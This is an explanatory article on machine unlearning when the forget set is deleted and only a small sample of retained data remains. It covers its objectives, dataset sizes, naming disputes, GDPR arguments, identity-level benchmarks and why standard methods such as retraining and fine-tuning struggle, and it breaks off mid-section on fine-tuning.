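# Zero-glance machine unlearning with little retained data

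## Class unlearning and the data that the zero-glance setting withholds

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it no longer carries the influence of some part of its training data. In class unlearning, that part is a whole category. For example, a network that sorts photographs into ten kinds of object might have to lose the truck category and still sort the other nine about as well as before. Its developers could train a new network without any truck pictures, but for a large model that is slow and expensive. Unlearning methods instead modify the existing network and aim for a similar result with much less computation.

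Most such methods assume that the training data, including the truck pictures, are still available. In *Synthetic Forgetting without Access*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2025) formalised a harder setting, which they call few-shot zero-glance. The unlearning procedure may not read any truck pictures and gets only a small share of the pictures in the other nine classes, 5 to 20% in their main experiments. A provider might be in this position because it has already deleted the truck pictures to satisfy a privacy request, or because it did not want to pay to store all the other pictures. Nearly all the evidence comes from small image classifiers, so the definitions below describe that kind of model.

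### The classifier and its two parts

An image classifier is a function f(x; θ) that takes an image x and returns one score for each of K classes. The symbol θ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. ResNet-18, a small standard network that turns up throughout this literature, has about eleven million of them. The training set D consists of n pairs (x_i, y_i) of an image and its label, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss small:

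L(D; θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i, f(x_i; θ))

The loss ℓ is normally cross-entropy. The network turns its scores into probabilities, and the loss on one image is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.01, a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The weights at the end of training are θ_0, and the network with those weights is the original model.

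The network can be divided into two parts. The feature extractor is every layer except the last, and it turns an image into a feature vector, which has 512 numbers in ResNet-18. The classifier head is the last layer. It holds one row of weights and one constant per class, and a class's score is the dot product of its row with the feature vector, plus its constant. With ten classes, the head has 5,130 parameters, roughly one in two thousand of the network's total.

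With this split, deleting the truck row from the head is enough to stop the network from answering "truck". But the feature extractor is unchanged, so anyone who attaches a new row and trains it on some truck pictures can expect to recover the class with little effort. *Fast Yet Effective Machine Unlearning* (Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues, 2021) leaves this method out of its comparisons because deleting the row removes no information from the model and might draw attention to what the provider wanted to hide.

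### The retrained model as reference

Class unlearning divides the training set into a forget set D_f, which contains all training examples of the class or classes to be removed, and a retained set D_r, which contains the rest. The usual reference for success is the retrained model, which is trained from scratch on D_r alone with the same procedure.

There is a formal version of "as good as retrained". Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, restate the standard definition, which goes back to Neel and colleagues in 2021. Let A be the training algorithm and U the unlearning algorithm. Both involve chance (starting weights, the order of the data), so each produces a distribution over models. U achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

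Pr[A(D_r) ∈ R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U(A(D), D_f, D) ∈ R] + δ

and the same inequality holds with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no collection of models is more than about 10.5% likelier to come out of one procedure than out of the other, so an observer with one model in hand could hardly tell which procedure produced it. Look also at the arguments of U. They include the forget set and the entire training set, so full access is already part of the notation.

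Neither Tarun and colleagues nor Song and colleagues prove a bound of this sort for their methods. They rely mainly on two measurements. Forget accuracy is accuracy on the removed classes after unlearning, and should be zero. Retain accuracy is accuracy on the remaining classes, and should stay near the original model's. Papers measure these accuracies on different images. Song and colleagues define them on D_f and D_r, while Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning with Proxy Adversarial Data Generation*, use held-out test images.

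The target for forget accuracy is zero, rather than the 10% that blind guessing among ten classes would score, because the reference model is retrained only on D_r. No picture in D_r has the label "truck", so training on D_r pushes the truck score down on every image and never up. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Tarun and colleagues removed one, two, four and seven classes from two kinds of network, and the retrained model's forget accuracy was 0 every time.

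Forget accuracy means little without retain accuracy. The same experiments included Fisher forgetting, an older method that adds targeted noise to the weights. It reduced a ResNet-18's forget accuracy from 81.01% to 0%, but it also reduced retain accuracy from 77.86% to 10.85%, about the same as the 11% expected from guessing among the nine remaining classes. Such damage to the remaining classes is called over-unlearning, and any method that aggressively removes the forgotten class risks it.

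Some researchers dispute whether the retrained model should be the standard for unlearning. Tarun and colleagues removed one class from ResNet-18 and measured straight-line distances between the models' weights. Their unlearned model was 164.06 from the original and 185.14 from the retrained model, while the retrained model was only 81.96 from the original. Their model still did well on their tests, so they concluded that many sets of weights can count as having forgotten, and that the retrained model is just one of them. *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning* (Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, 2022) follows this reasoning and compares models' outputs instead of their weights.

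The point about weights is surely right, but it weakens the formal definition less than it might seem to. Two retraining runs with different random seeds can also produce very different weights, which is why the definition compares distributions rather than single models. A model whose weights are far from the retrained model's is an equally good endpoint only if the tests it passed could detect leftover knowledge of the class, and whether they could is a separate and harder question.

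### Exact and approximate unlearning

The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) sorts methods by whether they retrain on the remaining data. Exact unlearning retrains the model, and work on it aims to make the retraining faster. Approximate unlearning changes the existing weights directly instead of retraining.

The best-known exact scheme, SISA, splits the training data into non-overlapping shards before training begins. When somebody asks for the deletion of one example, the provider retrains only on the shard that held it. This saves computation for one photograph, but the saving mostly disappears for a whole class, because the 5,000 trucks will be scattered over all the shards unless the provider sorted the data by class. Exact methods also need the retained set, so a provider that has lost most of it cannot use them. Every method for the few-shot zero-glance setting is therefore approximate.

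### Whole classes and single examples

Chen and colleagues distinguish three targets of unlearning. Sample-level unlearning removes particular training examples, feature-level unlearning removes an attribute, such as race or gender, that has come to influence the model's decisions, and class-level unlearning removes everything tied to one label.

*An Information Theoretic Approach to Machine Unlearning* (Foster, Fogarty and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset of a million black cats and a million white dogs, from which someone withdraws one cat picture. A model retrained without that picture would be practically the same and would still label it "cat", so the correct response to the request is to change almost nothing. A method that forced accuracy on the picture to zero would move the model away from the retrained reference.

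Triantafillou and colleagues measure this with a memorisation score that Feldman introduced in 2020. The score is the probability that a model predicts an example's given label when the example is in its training data, minus that probability when the example is left out. It is close to zero for an ordinary cat picture. It is high for a cat mislabelled "chair", because no model would give that answer without having trained on that picture.

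Triantafillou and colleagues want separate terms for two goals. "Untraining" would mean removing only the effect of the given examples. "Unlearning" would mean removing the whole concept or behaviour that the examples illustrate, with a reference model trained on no instance of it. The two goals differ when the forget set holds only some of the instances and coincide when it holds all of them. They coincide in class unlearning, because D_f is by definition all the training examples with the label. A forget accuracy of zero is therefore a sensible target when forgetting a class, but a poor one when forgetting a handful of photographs.

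The zero-glance setting also depends on the fact that a class's name is enough to specify the forget set. A request to remove trucks need only name the class, and the remaining labels determine the retained set, whereas a request to remove one photograph must identify that photograph. A class name is not enough when the examples to be forgotten don't have their own label. *Few-shot Unlearning by Model Inversion* (Yoon, Nam and colleagues, 2022) considers a digit classifier whose training data include hundreds of sevens written with a crossbar and wrongly labelled "2". Because no label separates these sevens from the other digits, someone has to supply examples of them.

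How well class removal matches a real deletion request depends on what the classes are. In face recognition each person is a class, so removing the class removes the person. Chundawat and colleagues also mention a patient who asks to be removed from a medical model. But the classes of a diagnostic model are ordinarily conditions, and one patient's scans are a few samples among many in one or more of those classes, so class unlearning does not help that patient.

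### The objective with full access

Suppose for the moment that the unlearning procedure can read everything. Song and colleagues write its task as a single minimisation over the weights:

minimise −λ L(D_f; θ) + (1 − λ) L(D_r; θ), with λ between 0 and 1

The retain term, (1 − λ) L(D_r; θ), is ordinary training on the remaining classes. Making it small keeps them working. The forget term, −λ L(D_f; θ), has its sign reversed, so making it small means making the loss on the forgotten class large. In practice one starts at θ_0 and takes repeated small steps of size η:

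θ ← θ + η [ λ ∇L(D_f; θ) − (1 − λ) ∇L(D_r; θ) ]

Here ∇L is the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. Each step pushes the loss up on trucks and down on everything else, and λ sets the balance between the two. If L is an average over examples, the two sets count equally at λ = 0.5. With 5,000 trucks and 45,000 other pictures, each truck then counts nine times as much as each of the others.

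Unlearning needs a forget term to move the model away from its starting point, θ_0. The loss on D_r is already low there, and its gradient is small and does not specifically target what the model learned about trucks. The reference model can be trained by minimising L(D_r; θ) alone because retraining starts from random weights, which hold no information about trucks.

The objective as written has no minimum, however, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the forget term therefore has no lower one. Lowering the probability of "truck" on truck pictures from 0.01 to 0.000001 raises the cross-entropy from 4.6 to 13.8. This improves the objective greatly, though the classifier got those pictures wrong both times. Song and colleagues point out the same defect in the equivalent objective for the generator that their method trains. Procedures built on this formula have to stop early, weight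 the forget term lightly or reshape it. Even with all the data available, the formula gives a direction in which to change the classifier but does not specify the retrained model.

### The same objective with the data withheld

The zero-glance constraint removes D_f. The procedure may not read any example from it, at any stage. The few-shot constraint replaces D_r with a retained sample D_rs, a subset much smaller than D_r. Song and colleagues rewrite the objective to match:

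minimise −λ L(Y_f; f(x̃; θ)) + (1 − λ) L(D_rs; θ)

Y_f is the set of removed labels, and x̃ stands for synthetic inputs that take the place of the missing images.

Withholding data affects the two terms differently. The forget term lacks real images of the forgotten class. A loss needs an input as well as a label, and the label "truck" does not describe what trucks look like. Any x̃ makes the expression computable, but raising the loss on grey static labelled "truck" need not change how the network classifies a real truck. The term's effect therefore depends on where x̃ comes from, which the formula does not specify.

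If D_rs is a random sample of D_r, the retain term starts as a fair but noisy estimate of the average loss over D_r. It stops being fair as training continues, because the weights fit the same few images more and more closely, and the loss on those images becomes a worse guide to the loss on the other 95%.

The procedure still has the weights θ_0, the name of the class to be forgotten, and the retained sample. With the weights, it can run the network on any input it constructs and compute how the output would change with each weight or pixel. The class name is in practice the position of one row in the head. The retained sample contains real pictures with correct labels from every class except the one to be forgotten. The formal setting supplies no training logs, intermediate checkpoints or stored gradients.

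Song and colleagues consider unlearning successful if the expected loss on D_f is much greater than before and the expected loss on D_r is about the same. The procedure has neither D_f nor the full D_r. A provider could set aside part of D_rs to estimate retain accuracy, but that would leave even less data for training. It could not measure forget accuracy without finding new truck pictures. Researchers can report forget accuracy because they only simulate the deletion, withholding the truck pictures from the unlearning procedure but keeping them for evaluation.

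### How much data is left

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* reports that each has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of 5,000 images, and CIFAR-100 has a hundred classes of 500. Song and colleagues remove one or four classes from CIFAR-10 and one or ten from CIFAR-100, and keep 5, 10 or 20% of every remaining class. This leaves 250, 500 or 1,000 images per remaining class in CIFAR-10, and 25, 50 or 100 in CIFAR-100.

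| Dataset | Classes removed | Forget set | Retained set | Sample at 5% | Sample at 10% | Sample at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 2,250 (250 per class) | 4,500 (500 per class) | 9,000 (1,000 per class) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 1,500 (250 per class) | 3,000 (500 per class) | 6,000 (1,000 per class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 1 | 500 | 49,500 | 2,475 (25 per class) | 4,950 (50 per class) | 9,900 (100 per class) |
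| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5,000 | 45,000 | 2,250 (25 per class) | 4,500 (50 per class) | 9,000 (100 per class) |

Removing one class from CIFAR-10 and keeping 5% of the remaining data leaves 250 images in each of nine classes. Doing the same with CIFAR-100 leaves 25 images in each of 99 classes. The totals are similar, but on CIFAR-100 the procedure has to preserve each class with only 25 examples, and some classes are closely related, such as maple, oak, palm, pine and willow. The third dataset, Fashion-MNIST, has 6,000 small greyscale images of clothing per class, so 5% leaves 300.

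All of these samples are large by the standards of few-shot learning, where "few" commonly means one to five examples per class, and 1,000 pictures per class would not ordinarily be called few. The samples are also balanced, because the experimenters drew the same share from every class. A company's retained data might be unbalanced or missing some classes, and these experiments do not test that.

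Training from scratch shows that the shortage is still real. When Tarun and colleagues retrained a ResNet-18 on all the data from the nine remaining CIFAR-10 classes, retain accuracy was 78.32%, against 77.86% for their original model, so retraining on all of D_r did not reduce accuracy. Song and colleagues trained from scratch on only the retained sample. Accuracy on the nine classes fell from 90.23% for their original model to 47.21% with a 5% sample and 69.38% with a 20% sample. They label this baseline "Retrain", but it is not the retrained model defined above, so a method that beats it has not necessarily beaten the usual reference.

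### Where the names come from

Tarun and colleagues coined "zero-glance" in 2021. They imagined a user who can demand that a company delete her data immediately and remove its influence from the model within some time limit. After the deletion, the company has only other people's data to work with and can't use her pictures again, even to make the model forget them. The term covers only this restriction on the forget set and doesn't specify how much of the retained set survives.

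In practice they already worked with a subset of the retained data. Their method, which overwrites the class with specially constructed noise, used 1,000 images per remaining class on CIFAR-10 (20%) and 50 per remaining class on CIFAR-100 (10%). They also tried shares from 1% to 60%. They presented the method's need for only a small sample as an advantage, not as a rule of the setting, so "zero-glance" alone does not mean that retained data are scarce.

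A later proposal makes this concrete. Newatia, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, define "partially-blind" unlearning, in which the procedure never reads D_f but has the retained set and some auxiliary record from training. Their record is the gradient of the loss on the full dataset, stored when training ends. If L is a sum over examples, then

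∇L(D_f) = ∇L(D) − ∇L(D_r)

and the provider recovers the missing gradient by subtraction, at least for the weights at which it stored the record. With one class gone from CIFAR-10, a provider that could compute the right-hand side on only 2,250 of the 45,000 retained pictures would no longer have an exact identity, only an estimate. An unseen forget set is a much milder handicap when everything else is still on the disk.

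In November 2025, Song and colleagues added "few-shot" to "zero-glance", making the small sample a constraint and formally defining the two constraints together. They published the work in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026. The addition was useful, but "few-shot" already had another meaning. Yoon and colleagues use it to describe the data to be forgotten. Their procedure receives the model and a few examples of the unwanted data, such as a handful of the crossed sevens, and must infer the rest of that data without any other training data. This is nearly the reverse of the few-shot zero-glance setting, where the examples come from every class except the unwanted one. Yet Song and colleagues list the earlier method as representative of few-shot unlearning as they define it. The older usage also continues. Triantafillou and colleagues apply "few-shot" to a forget set that is small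 relative to the full set of instances, and Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, use it for removing a few facts from language models when the procedure receives those facts and no retained set.

"Zero-shot" is also ambiguous. Chundawat and colleagues introduced the term in January 2022 for unlearning with only the model's weights and the names of the classes to forget, without the forget set D_f or the retained set D_r. Foster and colleagues credit them with the term but define it as having the trained model and the forget set, without retained data. Chen and colleagues also use this second definition. Only the Chundawat definition fully satisfies the zero-glance constraint, because methods under the Foster definition use the forget set.

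*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) uses a clearer name, forget-only unlearning, for the setting that Foster and colleagues describe. The paper excludes retained data, logs, checkpoints, gradients and any other statistics, except what the model itself stores.

| Setting | Trained model | Forget set | Retained set | Other information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
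| Retraining | Not needed | None | All | None |
| Full access | Yes | All | All | None needed |
| Forget-only (Radić and colleagues) | Yes | All | None | None |
| Zero-shot in the sense of Foster and colleagues | Yes | All | None | None |
| Few-shot in the sense of Yoon and colleagues | Yes | A few examples | None | The purpose of the request |
| Partially-blind (Newatia and colleagues) | Yes | None | All | A record from training, such as a stored gradient |
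| Zero-glance (Tarun and colleagues) | Yes | None | Not limited by the term; a subset in practice | Class name |
| Few-shot zero-glance (Song and colleagues) | Yes | None | A small sample, 5 to 20% in the main tests | Class name |
| Zero-shot in the sense of Chundawat and colleagues | Yes | None | None | Class name |

Retraining satisfies the zero-glance constraint because it never uses the forget set. A provider that has deleted its truck pictures and kept everything else can always produce the reference model by retraining, so it would use unlearning to save money. Once the retained set has shrunk to a few hundred pictures per class, or to 25, the provider can't produce the reference model with any amount of computation, because the data needed to train it no longer exist.

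## Why a provider may have so little data

A provider in the few-shot zero-glance setting lacks the forget set because somebody asked the provider to delete it. Most of the other pictures are missing too, but that request doesn't explain why.

### The legal argument for deleting first

Song and colleagues defend the zero-glance constraint on legal grounds. They rely on Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, which lets people demand that a company erase their personal data. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

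1. Once someone withdraws consent, or the company no longer needs the data, Article 17(1) requires erasure "without undue delay".
2. A company that runs unlearning before it deletes the data may cache or copy them along the way.
3. Extra copies would violate the principle of storage limitation, under which a company may keep personal data only as long as its purpose requires, and could amount to unlawful processing.
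4. The company must therefore delete the data irreversibly first, and unlearn afterwards without them.

The second step is the weakest. Careless engineering could leave cached copies, but a company could avoid this by reading the pictures where they are already stored and then deleting them along with any temporary files. It would still keep the pictures a little longer, so the question is whether that delay is "undue". The GDPR does not require instant action. Article 12 gives a company one month to tell the person what it has done about a request, and up to two more months if the request is complex.

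Newatia and colleagues take the opposite view, that the GDPR permits a company to keep data temporarily for later unlearning, although they would prefer a stricter rule. Neither group cites a court or a data protection authority for its reading.

### What the authorities have said

In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the national authorities' joint body, answered questions from the Irish authority about models trained on personal data. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) does not assume that such models are anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract the personal data of people in the training set, or obtain them by querying the model. The national authorities have to judge this case by case.

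Whether a model is anonymous affects the order of deletion and unlearning because the duty to erase covers only personal data. If the model is anonymous, the provider only has to delete the stored pictures and has no reason under the GDPR to unlearn anything. If it is not, the provider presumably has to remove the person from the model as well, and Article 17 sets no order for the two tasks. A provider might even argue for keeping the pictures until it has finished unlearning, since Article 17 has an exception for processing that a legal obligation requires. Both that argument and the claim that unlearning has to wait until the pictures are deleted are speculative.

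The Board lists unlearning among the extra safeguards that a company may offer when it processes personal data without consent. In one example, people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the output. The company then uses those reports to assess unlearning techniques. A company that does this sees at least some of the data it is trying to remove, which the zero-glance constraint would forbid.

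Corrective orders give Song and colleagues more support. If a company trained a model on data it had no right to use, an authority can order it to erase the data, and the EDPB notes that the company could not process them afterwards. A provider that has carried out such an order is therefore under the zero-glance constraint by law. But the EDPB does not tell companies to delete the data before unlearning, either when it discusses unlearning or when it discusses corrective orders.

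Data protection authorities have not settled what erasure "without undue delay" means for ordinary back-up copies, so the phrase probably does not yet fix the order of steps for a neural network either. In 2025, 32 authorities examined how organisations handle erasure requests, and 764 organisations answered their questionnaire. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) names back-ups as one of seven recurring problems and suggests that further guidance may have to explain what the phrase means for them.

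A proposed change to the law concerns a different point. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws (summarised in Rijo's *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), it includes a new Article 88 bis, which would let companies use personal data without consent to develop and run AI models, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament will probably not settle its position until February 2027.

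The new article covers the legal basis for training, not the timing of erasure, but it could still reduce the number of successful erasure requests. Someone who gave consent can withdraw it, but someone whose data a company used on the basis of legitimate interest generally has to object, and the objection has to succeed. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states also want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. If the definition stays, authorities will still have to decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.

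### Exposure while requests wait

Newatia and colleagues have a better argument for deleting first, and it does not depend on how anyone reads the GDPR. They divide the risk to a person at time t into R_D(t), the risk from stored data, and R_M(t), the risk from the trained model. A break-in at the company belongs to the first kind, and an attacker who reconstructs training data from the weights belongs to the second. Neither can be negative, so the total risk up to time T only grows as T increases:

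∫₀ᵀ R_D(t) dt + ∫₀ᵀ R_M(t) dt

Because unlearning is expensive, companies often collect deletion requests and process them in batches, and Newatia and colleagues write that the data can wait for months. If a request arrives at time a and the batch runs at time b, immediate deletion saves the person

∫ₐᵇ R_D(t) dt

If the company processed deletion requests in a batch every three months and requests arrived evenly, the average wait would be about six weeks. A thief who broke in during that wait would get pictures that the owners had already asked the company to delete.

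Deletion can also have a drawback. If unlearning without the pictures leaves more of the person in the model than unlearning with them, the provider avoids a few weeks of R_D but has a higher R_M for as long as the model is in use. Newatia and colleagues' results suggest that this need not happen. When they removed a random tenth of CIFAR-100's training images, their method's forget accuracy differed from the retrained model's by 0.30 percentage points, compared with 13.14 for the closest method that read the forget set. But their method needs a stored gradient and the full retained set, which a provider in the few-shot zero-glance setting lacks, so the result doesn't apply there.

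The argument supports fast unlearning as much as unlearning without the data. The same method removed information about particular entities from Llama 2 7B, a language model, in under eight minutes. A company with a procedure that quick would not need to process requests in batches. It could unlearn the pictures on the day of the request, while they were still on disk, and delete them later that day.

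Newatia and colleagues present their work partly as groundwork for future legislation. They argue that lawmakers cannot require what is technically impossible, so stricter deletion deadlines must wait for methods that can meet them. This seems a better justification for the zero-glance constraint than the claim that the law already imposes it.

### Where the other pictures might have gone

A request to delete one class does not oblige the provider to discard its data on the other classes. The reasons for the few-shot constraint are mostly practical, and researchers tend to assert them rather than document them.

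Song and colleagues argue that a provider will want to use as little data as possible because complying with deletion requests costs it money and earns it none. But this doesn't explain why a provider would have little data, since one that still has all its pictures and picks 5% of them to save computing time can go back for more if the result is poor.

Chundawat et al. and Foster et al. both mention the cost of storage, but this reason is unconvincing at the scale of the published experiments. Uncompressed, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 take up about 154 megabytes, less than four times the size of a ResNet-18's weights. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) uses VGGFace2, a dataset of about 3.31 million pictures of 9,131 people's faces. Cropped to 112 by 112 pixels, as in that work, the whole dataset would take up roughly 125 gigabytes uncompressed and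 fit on a laptop. Storage could be a burden for a company that trains on video or billions of pictures, but Song et al. test nothing of that size.

Licences are a more plausible reason. Chundawat and colleagues write that some organisations offer datasets for a limited time and that companies often pay for each access, so going back to the data for every deletion request would be expensive. To support the claim about limited-time access, they link only to the general machine-learning pages of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. They do not cite a contract or name a company that lost its training data when a licence ran out.

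Public datasets sometimes disappear. In 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million pictures of celebrities and other people. In 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew their dataset 80 Million Tiny Images because it contained offensive labels and images, and asked everyone who had downloaded it to delete their copies. Researchers have continued to use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are subsets of that collection. A withdrawal therefore leaves a provider without the data only if the provider kept no copy or deletes its copy when asked.

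Some companies never had the training data. Chundawat and colleagues observe that many firms use only the trained model, and anyone who downloads published weights is in that position. One of the three scenarios in the EDPB's Opinion covers a company that deploys a model someone else developed unlawfully. The EDPB expects the deploying company to have checked where the training data came from, and notes that the developer may have to notify it of an erasure. So a company that has only the weights could well learn that it has something to remove. Foster and colleagues add that the developers may simply not have thought about unlearning when they built the model.

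The law can also require a provider to delete the retained data without a request from another person. De Min, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Personal Data from a Single Image*, assume that a company discards its entire training set after training, because the law forbids keeping personal data longer than necessary. They cite a 1995 directive, but the GDPR, which replaced it, contains the same principle. Whether the principle applies depends on the company's purpose, and a company that expects to retrain its model can argue for keeping the data. The EDPB also accepts that if a company cannot erase only the unlawful part of a dataset, an authority may order it to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both. An order that covered only the dataset would leave the company with a working model and no data to repair it with.

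Most of these causes would leave the provider with no original data at all. After a licence expires, a storage-limitation rule takes effect or somebody else's weights are downloaded, the provider would not normally have a random 5% of every class. It might collect some pictures of its own, but those could differ from the original training data. The setting is more plausible if the provider pays for each access, because it could buy a small sample again, or if it deliberately archived a sample and deleted the rest. But a provider that planned ahead and archived a balanced sample could also have stored a gradient, which the formal setting rules out. The experiments thus cover a fairly narrow case, and the stricter setting of Chundawat and colleagues, with no original data, may be more common.

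### One person is seldom a whole class

The legal and security arguments both start from a person who wants to be forgotten, but the experiments remove a whole class, such as trucks. Choi and Na (2023) object in *Towards Machine Unlearning Benchmarks* that class unlearning often fails to match real requests because of this difference. Like the patient in a diagnostic model, a person whose pictures helped train an age classifier has no class of their own. Class unlearning also cannot apply to a classifier with two classes, because removing one leaves nothing to distinguish.

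To test existing methods on such requests, Choi and Na built MUFAC, a dataset of more than 13,000 face pictures from South Korea. Each picture is labeled with one of eight age groups and a number that identifies the person. They trained a ResNet-18 to predict the age group and then tried to make it forget some of the people. They measured the result with a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a picture was in the training data and would be right half the time by chance. Their attack uses the model's loss on each picture, which tends to be lower for pictures the model has trained on.

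The attack was right 71.4% of the time on the original model, 54.5% on a model retrained without those people, and 69.9% after UNSIR, the noise-based method with which Tarun and colleagues introduced the zero-glance setting. UNSIR builds its noise for a class label, and in MUFAC individual people don't have their own labels. Missing data do not explain UNSIR's failure, because the test let every method read both the forget set and the retained set.

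The usual reply is that in face recognition each person is a class. *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, for example, uses 200 people from VGGFace2, with 400 training pictures each, and removes one person, or 0.5% of the training data. Under the few-shot constraint, a 5% sample would leave 20 pictures of each of the other 199 people.

The reply is right about classifiers of this kind, but many face recognition systems discard the classifier head after training and identify people by comparing feature vectors, so they can recognise people who were never in the training data. Even a model retrained without a person's pictures might match two photographs of that person. A forget accuracy of zero in the original classifier would therefore give little assurance that the system can no longer recognise them.

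A provider could also have to erase a whole class without any individual request. If a company had unlawfully scraped all its pictures of one category, an authority could order it to erase that part of the dataset, which would be exactly one class. The powers that the EDPB describes allow such an order, but the case is hypothetical and much rarer than a person wanting their photographs deleted.

### Forgetting a person from a single picture

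De Min and colleagues answer the objection by changing the task. In their benchmark, One-Shot Unlearning of Personal Identities (1-SHUI), the model predicts facial attributes or age groups, and the company has discarded all its training data. A person who wants to be forgotten sends the company one picture of themselves, which the model has never trained on and the company deletes after use. The procedure therefore uses neither the forget set nor a retained sample.

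The picture is necessary because the model has no output corresponding to the person. Methods that reconstruct a missing class work backwards from the model's score for that class, and De Min and colleagues point out that these methods cannot recover information that has no output of its own.

The proposed method, MetaUnlearn, simulates deletion requests from randomly chosen people in the training set while the company still has the data. It updates the model by one gradient step, using one picture of each person and a loss function that is itself a small neural network. It then adjusts the small network to bring the model's loss on those people's other pictures closer to its loss on pictures of strangers. After many simulated requests, the company can delete the training set and keep the learned loss function for real ones.

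The table shows the score on the removed people's training pictures. This score is accuracy for MUFAC. For the two celebrity datasets, it is mean average precision, a similar measure for predicting many attributes. Bad Teacher is an earlier method that uses the entire training set.

| Dataset and people removed | Original model | Retrained model | MetaUnlearn | Bad Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
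| CelebA-HQ, 20 | 83.0 | 78.6 | 82.6 | 82.3 |
| CelebA-HQ, 50 | 83.8 | 79.1 | 82.5 | 81.9 |
| CelebA, 5 | 81.8 | 79.1 | 81.9 | 79.5 |
| CelebA, 10 | 83.0 | 80.4 | 82.9 | 82.2 |
| MUFAC, 5 | 99.3 | 70.0 | 98.5 | 67.3 |
| MUFAC, 10 | 99.7 | 76.8 | 91.8 | 67.9 |

The target is the retrained model's score rather than zero, because a model can recognize a smile on someone it never trained on. On the celebrity datasets, the original model is already within five points of that target, so there is little room to show that unlearning has worked. The gap is wide on MUFAC, but MetaUnlearn closed almost none of it when five people were removed. It did better with ten people removed, but accuracy on the test set, which contains only other people, fell from 77.4% to 74.1%.

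Membership inference gives more favourable results in some of the tests. De Min and colleagues set their attack to wrongly flag only 0.01% of pictures from outside the training data. With 50 people to remove from CelebA-HQ, it correctly flagged 6.10% of their pictures before unlearning and 0.04% after MetaUnlearn. With ten people to remove from CelebA, the rate fell only from 29.76% to 19.05%.

De Min and colleagues attribute the poor results on MUFAC to its family photographs, in which the same person may appear as a newborn and as a teenager. One recent portrait gives little information about what the model learned from the baby pictures. They found the same pattern in a broader check. The further the supplied picture's feature vector was from the average for the person's training pictures, the further the unlearned model's score was from the retrained model's.

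A follow-up from October 2026, *Memory-Coupled Unlearning for Data-Absent Identity Forgetting* (Fan, Chen and colleagues), splits the data the same way but relaxes the rules. It attaches an external memory to the model before any requests arrive. For each person in the training data, the memory holds a prototype, a summary of the feature vectors of that person's pictures. When someone asks to leave, the company deletes their prototype and then briefly retrains the model with the one supplied picture and the retained set. Once the memory was built, this was up to 54.8 times faster than retraining from scratch.

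The method does not need the original forget set, but it still needs the retained data, so it meets only one of the two constraints. Fan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that deleting a prototype does not by itself remove the person from the model's weights. They treat the prototypes as privacy-sensitive because each one comes from a particular person's pictures. The company has to store one for every person in the training data until that person asks to be removed.

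## How ordinary unlearning methods fail when data are missing

Researchers designed the standard unlearning methods for providers that still have their training data. Each method uses some of the training images to calculate changes to the model's weights, so how it fails depends on which images are missing.

| Method | Training pictures it uses | What it does with them |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Retained set | Trains a new network from random weights |
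| Fine-tuning | Retained set | Continues training the original network without the removed class |
| Gradient ascent | Forget set, often with the retained set | Raises the loss on the removed class |
| Random relabelling | Forget set, usually with the retained set | Trains the network to give the removed class random wrong labels |
| Fisher forgetting | Retained set (sources disagree about the forget set) | Adds noise to the weights, most of it where the retained classes should suffer least |
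| SalUn | Forget set and retained set | Relabels the removed class, but changes only the weights that respond most strongly to it |

### Retraining on a small sample

A retrained network learns only from the retained pictures, so its accuracy falls when there are few of them. In the CIFAR-10 test by Song and colleagues, retraining on a 5% sample gave a retain accuracy of 47.21%, compared with 90.23% for the original model. A 10% sample raised it only to 58.43%.

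Overfitting is the obvious explanation. A ResNet-18 has enough weights to fit 2,250 pictures almost perfectly, partly by relying on details, such as a patch of background, that coincide with a label only in that sample.

Song and colleagues describe the failure as underfitting, and their training schedule may have contributed to it. They kept the original model's settings of 100 passes through the data in batches of 32 pictures, which gives about 156,000 weight updates on the full training set but only about 7,100 on the 5% sample. Longer training might have recovered some accuracy, but it is unlikely to have closed a gap of 43 points.

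### Fine-tuning and the choice of learning rate

Fine-tuning starts from the original weights, so it does not have to learn the nine remaining classes again. Its weakness is that retained pictures contain very little information about what to forget. Write z_j for the network's score for class j and p_j for the probability it assigns to that class. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score is

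∂ℓ/∂z_j = p_j − 1 if j is the picture's label, and p_j otherwise

Suppose a picture shows a car, and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.001. The gradient on the truck score is then only 0.001, and its effect on the weights depends on the car's features, so the update hardly involves what the network has learned about actual trucks.

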